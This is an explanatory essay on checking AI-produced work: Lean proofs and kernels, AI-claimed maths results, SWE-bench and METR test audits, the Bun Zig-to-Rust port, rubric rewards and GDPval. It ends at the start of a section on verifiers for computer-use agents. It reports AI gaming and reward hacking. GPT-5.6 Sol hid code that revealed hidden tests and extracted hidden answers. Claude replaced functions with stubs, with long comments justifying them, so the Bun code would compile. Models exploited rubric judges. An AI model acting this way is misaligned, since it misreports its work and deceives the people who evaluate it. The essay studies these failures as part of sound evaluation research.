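Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so an extra axiom is easy to detect. noze's company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* names the three axioms that Mathlib normally uses. Roughly, they let mathematicians treat logically equivalent statements as equal, choose an element from any non-empty collection, and treat related objects as the same object. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 modules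 of Alpöge's proof and found that its five main theorems depend only on these three axioms.

The kernel can have bugs. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published two post-mortems of such bugs in August 2026. In October, he wrote in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in the kernel. This matters for training as well as for accepting proofs, because a model can learn to trigger kernel bugs.

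Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a false proof would have to get past all of them. One, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and that proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. A bug in the compiler could still make con-leche misbehave, so another kernel, con-ron, uses the same method in a different programming language. Alpöge's proof passed both, along with the official kernel and several third-party checkers. An error in the logic would now go undetected only if programs that different people wrote in different languages had matching flaws.

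### The cost of translation

Most mathematics exists only in ordinary language, and translating it into a formal language makes it much longer. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, defines the *de Bruijn factor* as the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. The blog's author suspects that the factor is very large in theoretical computer science, which would explain why the field has few formal proofs.

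Until recently, people did most of the work of formalising proofs. According to Lean FRO (2026), Peter Scholze had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs. Johan Commelin's team formalised it with only minor corrections, although they never fully understood the argument. In another project, software engineers slowly filled in parts of the prime number theorem in a few free hours at the weekend, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

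AI agents have drastically reduced the time needed to formalise a proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, with a five-year grant. In August 2026, Claude agents formalised it in eleven days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, and Buzzard compiled the code himself. Anthropic (2026) counts 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, including about 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate.

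The startup Axiom Math has since translated the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, into Lean. According to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, about 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines of code, or roughly 2,090 lines a page. Some of this expansion is probably because AI agents are under little pressure to write concisely. But easier translation also leaves people with far more formal statements and definitions to read, and Lean cannot check those for them.

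### The Navier–Stokes claim

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The equations describe the motion of a fluid:

∂ₜu + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f,  ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth.

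OpenAI's theorem is that for every positive viscosity there is a smooth force that makes a fluid initially at rest "blow up". The flow is smooth until time 1 and its energy stays bounded, but its highest speed grows without limit as time 1 approaches. The agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write and verify a Lean version.

The outside force led some people to doubt that this settles the prize problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of how the company rates its own result. That is weak evidence, because Clay's official problem statement offers four ways to win and two of them allow a force. OpenAI also said it published the proof to report on the progress of its models. Clay said on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review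 would be unhurried, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The version without a force remained open.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result from the first day. In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof and the written paper contain different arguments, so the check did not cover the argument in the paper.

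A small example shows that a Lean proof can be valid even when the argument it was meant to formalise is wrong. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT was given a false proof that factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and was asked to write that argument in Lean. At x = 0 the polynomial is 1, but the false factorisation gives −1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. Anyone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was right.

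In OpenAI's paper, one lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a quantity using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it requires m + 5. Since the input is infinitely smooth, the difference may not matter to the final theorem, but the paper's stronger lemma remains unchecked. For another estimate, about pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

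Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore much better supported than the paper's proof. The formal proof is enough for readers who only want to know whether fluids can blow up in this way, but anyone reusing a lemma from the paper should check it first.

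Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation of mathematical text is, in general, harder than deciding whether programs halt. As with halting, no method can work on every text. A mathematician can still compare a particular paper with its Lean code, and an author can write the paper to match the code.

On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming a blow-up with no outside force. One step depends on a file of numerical data that they did not release with the paper. Until they do, nobody else can fully check the result.

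### The October manuscripts

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on October 6, in 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model wrote them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that around 45% of the manuscripts include some Lean code. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives 42% for the main results alone. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

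OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but that is a poor estimate of the true error rate because mathematicians could have read only a small part of the release in a day.

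None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is consistent with formal checking preventing such errors, but it is weak evidence, because all three withdrawals came from a single mistake and more than half of the papers lacked Lean code anyway. The way Lean works is a better reason to think formal checking helps, since its kernel would reject a step with the wrong sign. However, Xena warned in November that nobody had systematically tested whether the Lean code in the release proves the intended statements without extra assumptions.

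The manuscripts include claimed proofs of several famous conjectures. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, one is the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. The group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the findings.

Another manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. This follows from Alpöge's theorem that every zero in the relevant region has real part exactly 1/2. The claim is now as secure as his later proof, but that proof doesn't check the steps of OpenAI's argument, which could still be wrong.

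OpenAI announced three more results on October 26. It released its model's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. OpenAI also claims to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, the subject of another Millennium Prize Problem, exists in the mathematical sense. Outsiders can't check that claim because OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considers it.

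By late November, the Riemann proof had the strongest independent confirmation of any of these results. Clay's website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on November 22. Under the prize rules, a solution must have been in print for at least two years and be generally accepted by mathematicians, so a formal check alone can't win the prize.

### Whether a theorem is new or worth proving

A correct proof may repeat something already known. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that the list's maintainer had missed. Lean could have confirmed that the solutions were correct, but checking whether they were new required a literature search.

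Lean doesn't test whether anyone can learn from a proof either. Buzzard thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat formalisation. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes how a senior colleague of its author tried to read one of the October manuscripts, on a favourite problem of his, and found it unintelligible. As a journal editor, he would have rejected it at once. This is only one reader's reaction and doesn't show that the proof is wrong, but mathematicians read proofs partly for methods they can use elsewhere.

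People can recover some of this afterwards. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already circulated a draft that explains the methods in the Riemann proof. But Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who are generally optimistic about AI in their field, warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that formalising everything as quickly as possible could do lasting damage. They are concerned about how people do the work, which a kernel can't assess even when it accepts every line.

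## Software tests: what passing them shows

A software test runs a program on one input and compares the output with what the programmer expected. It covers only that case, whereas a formal proof about even numbers covers every even number. A *test suite* is a collection of tests that developers rerun whenever they change the code. It is an outcome check because it tests only what the program does.

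Here is a short function that should tell whether a year is a leap year, followed by three tests:

```
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap_year(2024) == True
assert is_leap_year(2023) == False
assert is_leap_year(2000) == True
```

The leap-year function returns `True` for any year divisible by 4, and it passes all three tests. But it also returns `True` for 1900, which was not a leap year, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The test for 2000 misses this error because 2000 is divisible by 400, so the function's simpler rule gives the right answer.

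A test suite samples a program's behaviour, so a faulty program can pass by chance. If a fault affects 1% of inputs, 50 independent random tests will all miss it with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Bringing that below 5% takes about 300 tests. Trying every input is rarely possible. A function that takes one 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all would take about 585 years at a billion tests per second.

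Programmers usually choose their test inputs deliberately. Anyone who remembers the century rule for leap years would test 1900, and that one test is more useful than hundreds of random ones. But a programmer who forgot the rule when writing the function will probably forget it again when writing the tests. The same problem arises when one language model writes both the function and the tests.

### How SWE-bench scores a patch

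SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, measures AI systems with tests that programmers had written for their own projects. Each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or a request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and from the change that people made to resolve it. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before that change. It then writes a *patch*, a set of edits to the code. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, two sets of tests decide whether the patch counts:

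- tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the patch resolves the issue
- regression tests, which pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards

The patch has to pass every test in both sets, and the model never sees the tests. A patch that does nothing fails the first set, and one that resolves the issue by breaking another feature should fail the second.

Because these tests come from the human change, an equally good alternative sometimes fails them. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove problems with such tests. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

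In the six months to February 2026, the best score on this set rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were limiting it. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of the 138 problems.

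In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required specific details of the human solution. In one problem, the task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, one human change had fixed three separate issues in a mathematics library, but the model received the description of only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

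Most of these are false fails. About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, so the best score of 80.9% was already close to the limit for a model that could not guess the missing details.

Some models did pass problems of this kind, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning included a recollection that such a parameter had perhaps been added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. This knowledge apparently came from its training data. It helps a model pass the tests but is little evidence of skill at fixing unfamiliar code. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the human fixes, and it has stopped reporting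 scores on the benchmark.

### Tests that accept bad work

OpenAI's February audit was a poor way to look for false passes because it started from problems that o3 often failed. A test that accepts incomplete patches makes a problem easier, so such tests would more likely be among the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports an audit that looked for both errors in the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had recommended this harder benchmark as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated these and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

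The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little of the requested feature, so that an incomplete patch can pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. One reason may be that false passes are harder to notice. When a correct patch fails, somebody can investigate the error message, but a false pass is found only if somebody thinks of the missing test.

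The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least 10 percentage points of the top score must come from broken tasks. Models could have passed those because the tests were weak, by guessing what the hidden tests required, or by recalling the original code. OpenAI found some signs of memorised solutions in SWE-bench Pro, though far fewer than in SWE-bench Verified.

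OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. According to The Decoder, OpenAI did not name a replacement, and the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its index of coding agents in June.

A benchmark's false passes and false fails can partly cancel out in the average score, but both do harm when a developer uses the same tests for training.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

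A patch can pass good tests and still be unwelcome to the *maintainers*, who decide what goes into a project. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has compared these two standards twice.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers read 15 of its patches and found none that a maintainer could merge (add to the project) as is. Of the four that had passed the tests, one still got the core function wrong, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch, while the original tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

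Four passing patches is a small sample, and the people who read them did not maintain the projects. METR (2026) ran a larger comparison with four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues, mixed with 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had previously accepted. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

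The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model scores 50% if the maintainers accept 34% of its patches. On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below the test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 35 points.

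Only some of these rejections expose a false pass. Maintainers turned down some patches because they didn't resolve the issue or broke other code, faults the tests had missed. They turned down others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which SWE-bench isn't meant to check, so those patches met the benchmark's specification but not the maintainers'. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models in the study.

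A model's *time horizon*, a popular measure of progress, depends heavily on whether tests or maintainers are used to judge its work. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR estimated a time horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by tests and about 8 minutes when judged by maintainers. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks. METR considers it well established that there is a large gap, but is much less sure that the gap is growing. Maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at models that led the field when they were released.

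METR also had maintainers read 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a good patch for only one issue. Despite the apparent conflict, this result is not directly comparable with OpenAI's audit. OpenAI asked whether a problem's tests could reject a correct patch, while METR asked whether they had rejected an acceptable one, and a badly written test can still reject a bad patch. METR's 31 patches were also not a random sample.

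The models were at a disadvantage in the study because each had a single attempt, while human contributors normally revise their work after a maintainer comments. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and thinks better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the share of patches that fail may differ for later models.

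Some benchmarks are now designed to score what maintainers want. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes one that combines tests with written criteria and other verifiers, and also covers style and whether the patch stays within its task. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. SWE-bench's tests, by contrast, required little new work because programmers had already written them for another purpose.

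### Passing the tests without doing the work

This version of the leap-year function also passes the three tests:

```
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

This function only lists the expected answers, so it is wrong for 2028 and almost every other leap year. The first version was a real attempt with a mistake in it. Both get the same test result, but anyone who reads the two functions can see the difference at once.

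Hiding the tests prevents this kind of copying, but an AI agent working on a computer may still be able to reward hack by editing the tests, finding a stored answer, or changing the program that reports the results. In METR's 2025 comparison, for example, the agent found the human solution on GitHub several times, and METR excluded those runs.

METR (2026) reported in June that cheating had made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to measure. On its own set of software tasks, METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed details of the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that showed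 the expected answer.

The model's time horizon depends on what METR does with those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model did the same things in all three rows. An outcome check alone would give the figure in the last row, but the other two figures require someone to judge how the model got its results.

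Each of the three ways to treat a run in which the model cheated has a flaw. Counting the run as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding it left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

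METR does not consider any of the figures robust. It thinks the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals, judging by the general trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. All three figures also count any exploit that METR missed as a success. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning and welcomes OpenAI's practice of not training against it. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

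### Checks that read the code

Tests run a program on a few inputs. Other checks analyze the code itself, and some of these can show that a property holds for every input.

*Type checking* is the most common. A programmer declares that `year` is a whole number, and the type checker rejects any code that would pass text instead. In many languages, the *compiler*, which turns source code into something a computer can run, does this before the code runs. The check covers all the code, but it only confirms that values have the right type. The faulty leap-year function passes because it takes a whole number and returns true or false, as it should.

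*Static analysis* covers other automatic ways of examining code without running it. An analyser might look for variables used before they are given a value, or files opened but never closed. No test can correctly determine whether every program will halt, and the same limit applies to most interesting questions about what programs do. An analyser must therefore miss some faults, raise some false alarms, or leave some cases undecided. The simplest analysers, called linters, look for suspicious patterns and breaches of style. Three of the four test-passing patches in METR's 2025 comparison had linting, formatting or typing problems. Many such problems take little effort to catch, and an agent could have run the tools and repaired the code before any person saw it.

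Code review can cover anything a reader notices, including whether the next programmer will understand the code, but it is less consistent than an automated test. The maintainers in METR's second study rejected about a third of the human patches, although their own projects had previously accepted them. The maintainers were working without the usual automatic checks. They also judged the same patches to be, on average, about 90% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably over small points.

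*Formal verification* is the strictest of these checks. Somebody writes a specification in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks a proof that the code meets it for every possible input. A fault that affects even one input in a billion would make the proof impossible.

A proof that a program meets its specification is only as useful as the specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Even then, a function that takes a year to sort a thousand names would pass, because the specification doesn't limit the running time.

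AI systems can now write verified software of some complexity. Claude, for example, wrote con-leche, a verified Lean kernel, but with too much human supervision to show that a model can do such work alone. The project's goal, "Never accept a contradiction", was also unusually clear. It is a short requirement that mathematicians can make exact, whereas few people could write down everything a web browser should do. If AI agents make proofs take much less work, as they have in mathematics, writing and reading specifications will become a larger share of the total work.

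### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and includes tools for packaging and testing JavaScript code. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in the language Zig. Zig programmers must release memory themselves, which led to crashes and memory leaks in Bun. Rust, another language, releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many programs that would use memory after releasing it.

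Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with up to about 64 copies of the model working at once under his supervision. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The model use would have cost around $165,000 at public prices. Sumner has a conflict of interest because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and now employs him.

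The work went through several checks in turn:

1. Claude translated 1,448 files one by one. For each file, two other copies of Claude looked for mistakes in the translation. At the end of this stage, none of the code worked yet.
2. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies of Claude divided among themselves and fixed.
3. Claude worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23.
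4. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

Claude gamed one of these checks. When Sumner asked it to get the code to compile, it replaced some of the functions that had errors with *stubs*, placeholders that compile but don't do the function's job. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem went away within hours. Bun's tests would probably have exposed many of the stubs later, because a function that does nothing tends to break the code that relies on it.

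The tests could play this part because they don't depend on the language of the program under test. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, and the same suite could run on both the old and the new version. If the tests had been in Zig and tied to the internals of the old code, Claude would have had to translate them too, and the same misunderstanding could have ended up in both the program and its tests. On Linux the suite makes about 1.39 million comparisons. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and that he checked that they were running.

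The suite showed the agents what was still broken and gave Sumner a standard for merging a million lines that he could not read in full. The old program provided another standard because it served as a detailed specification. Reviewers could compare each Rust file with its Zig original, and they found faults that the compiler had missed. In one case, the new code passed memory to another library and then released it while the library was still using it. Nobody repeated the port without the tests or without the reviewers, so how much each contributed is unknown.

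The new version passed every test but still had new faults. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port but not after it, all of which the team has since fixed. One came from a line that checks an assumption and, as part of the check, adds a file to a list. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent runs only in the version for developers. Everything worked there, but in the version that users receive, the file was never added to the list. Another regression came from a placeholder value of 64 that Claude never replaced. It cut the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

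The old version also had bugs that its very large test suite had not caught. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes, some of them simple memory leaks.

Since the merge, the team has added more *fuzzing*, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing has run Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, 100 billion times and led to around 15 fixes. Testing at that scale exposes even very rare faults, but only if they cause a crash or some other visible failure. A fuzzer that checked only for crashes would never find the mistake in the leap-year function, which returns the wrong answer without crashing.

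The Rust version of Bun is in wide use. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on it since June 2026, which Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the program. This is evidence that the Rust version works well enough for one demanding product, but not that it has few remaining faults.

Porting a program suits this method especially well, because the old program and its tests already define what the new one should do. Bun's developers had spent five years deciding how it should behave and recording many of those decisions as tests. A team building something new would have to make those decisions first, even with agents that write code quickly.

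## Rubrics and judges for work without an exact check

Unlike the Bun port, most office work has no old program or huge test suite to define success. Two good answers to a patient's question may share hardly any sentences, so a program can't check them against an answer key. Developers who want to train a model on such work can ask an expert to write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good response. A *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's work, then checks which criteria each response meets.

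### From criteria to a reward

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a typical form of the reward. The rubric for a request x has K criteria, and criterion k has the weight wₖ. The judge reads a response y and returns sₖ = 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ sₖ(x, y) / Σₖ wₖ

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. A doctor writes four criteria, and the judge applies them to two responses.

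| Criterion | Weight | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests another painkiller | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lists signs of bleeding to watch for | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The short response is five sentences long, all true. The long one fills two pages and claims that paracetamol is safe in any amount, which is dangerously false because an overdose can destroy the liver. The judge applies every criterion correctly, but none of them covers false statements or length, so the worse response scores higher.

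GRPO magnifies this small difference. If these were the only two attempts in a group, the mean reward would be 0.95 and the standard deviation 0.05. The long response would get an advantage of +1 and the short one −1, the same as if the long one had passed an answer check and the short one had failed.

The doctor could add a criterion with a negative weight for false medical claims. That would catch this response if the judge has accurate information about paracetamol, but the doctor can't foresee every way a response might go wrong.

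### What models learn from rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats an answer key as the simplest rubric, with one criterion, a weight of 1 and a program that tests for a match. The training algorithm needs only a number for each response, so it works the same way with four criteria and a model judge.

The two kinds of reward can also work together. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment that used answer checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The mixture did better than either reward alone. Other researchers have used rubrics in mathematics to penalise spurious steps that an answer key would miss, such as the crossed-out sixes. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable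 Domains*, propose using experts' rubrics to reward agents during a task instead of only at its end.

A rising rubric score is weak evidence that the work is getting better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model before and after rubric training. Strong model judges preferred the version from after training when they used the rubric, but the same class of judges preferred the version from before it when they rated responses on five dimensions of quality without the rubric. A model can gain points by covering everything in the rubric while its responses become longer, less precise and less relevant.

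Models gave both verdicts, so people might have disagreed with them. But a weak judge can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of judge reversed its preference when it had no rubric. Stronger judges applying the rubric reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

Judges also make mistakes about the criteria that are on the list. *Rubric Dropout* measures this by grading responses twice every 20 training steps, once with the judge used in training and once with a stronger judge from a different model family. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's scores level off or fall, the model has probably learned to exploit the training judge's mistakes. A judge that scores every response 0.1 too high wouldn't cause this divergence, because its whole curve would shift by the same amount. The stronger judge can be wrong too, so agreement between the two doesn't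 prove that the work is good.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add known biases to a judge so they can identify when a model starts to exploit one. This is hard in ordinary training because a real judge has several biases at once. They study how easily a model can discover each bias and how much it can gain from it.

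Developers can try to fix the rubric or the training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the list keeps changing. That should make it harder for the model to tailor its responses to particular criteria. It can't help with the paracetamol claim, though, because the rubric lacks the relevant criterion and removing others doesn't add it.

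### GDPval: experts as judges

A rubric-based score is useful only if it matches what people in the field would say about the work. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval uses their judgments directly. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turn their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations (*GDPval*, 2025). The products include legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025).

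The main results come from 220 of these tasks, which take an expert almost seven hours on average. Another expert in the same occupation reads the request and ranks a model's product against a human professional's, without being told which is which. One comparison takes over an hour. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model.

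Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best at the launch in September 2025, when experts judged 47.6% of its products to be as good as the human's or better. It did especially well on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. A single preference combines both qualities, and an expert impressed by the layout may forgive a wrong number. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work and formatting thoroughly, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Before that, more than half of its PDFs had contained unreadable black squares.

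The comparisons weren't perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader to make the same comparisons. They score each verdict as 1 for preferring the model's product, 0 for preferring the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts H and A is 1 − |H − A|. Average agreement was 65.7% between the automated grader and the experts, and 70.8% among the experts themselves.

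These figures are closer to each other than to perfect agreement, and the scale makes both look better than they are. A grader that called every comparison a tie, without examining the work, would score at least 50%. The experts scored about 21 points above that level and the automated grader about 16.

The automated grader runs on GPT-5, and its agreement with experts was below average for the work of capable OpenAI models. Models tend to favour their own writing, so training a model against a judge from the same family might reinforce that style. Both kinds of agreement were highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from an expert's, so grading becomes harder as models improve. OpenAI still recommends human experts, and it marks 12 of the 220 tasks as unsuitable for the automated grader, for reasons such as its lack of internet access.

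Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to rate GPT-5's products that had lost to the human's. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought the model's product was better. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. A win rate counts all of these equally as losses.

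Newer scores come from different versions of the test. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* gives models web access and ranks them by Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. Artificial Analysis listed Claude Opus 4.8 first in early June 2026, with a rating of 1890. An Elo rating is relative to the other models ranked, so it can't be compared with the 47.6% of products that matched or beat a human's.

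OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI made this measurement itself, and the gain doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

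The original GDPval requests include everything a worker needs to know, but in most jobs, finding that information is a large part of the work. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse. The research firm SemiAnalysis built its own benchmark, GDPx, partly in response to this problem. One of its finance tasks requires a model to find the facts about a company purchase in around 2,000 files. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model passed 12% of the work and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. The gap between this 12% and GDPval's 47.6% shouldn't be attributed to difficulty alone, because passing a task is a different standard from matching another person's product.

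### When an agent acts well but is blocked

A *computer-use agent* operates websites and programs by clicking and typing. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built the Universal Verifier, a model judge for such agents. It reads the agent's actions and screenshots and gives two scores. The process score is the share of rubric points the agent earned. The outcome score is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

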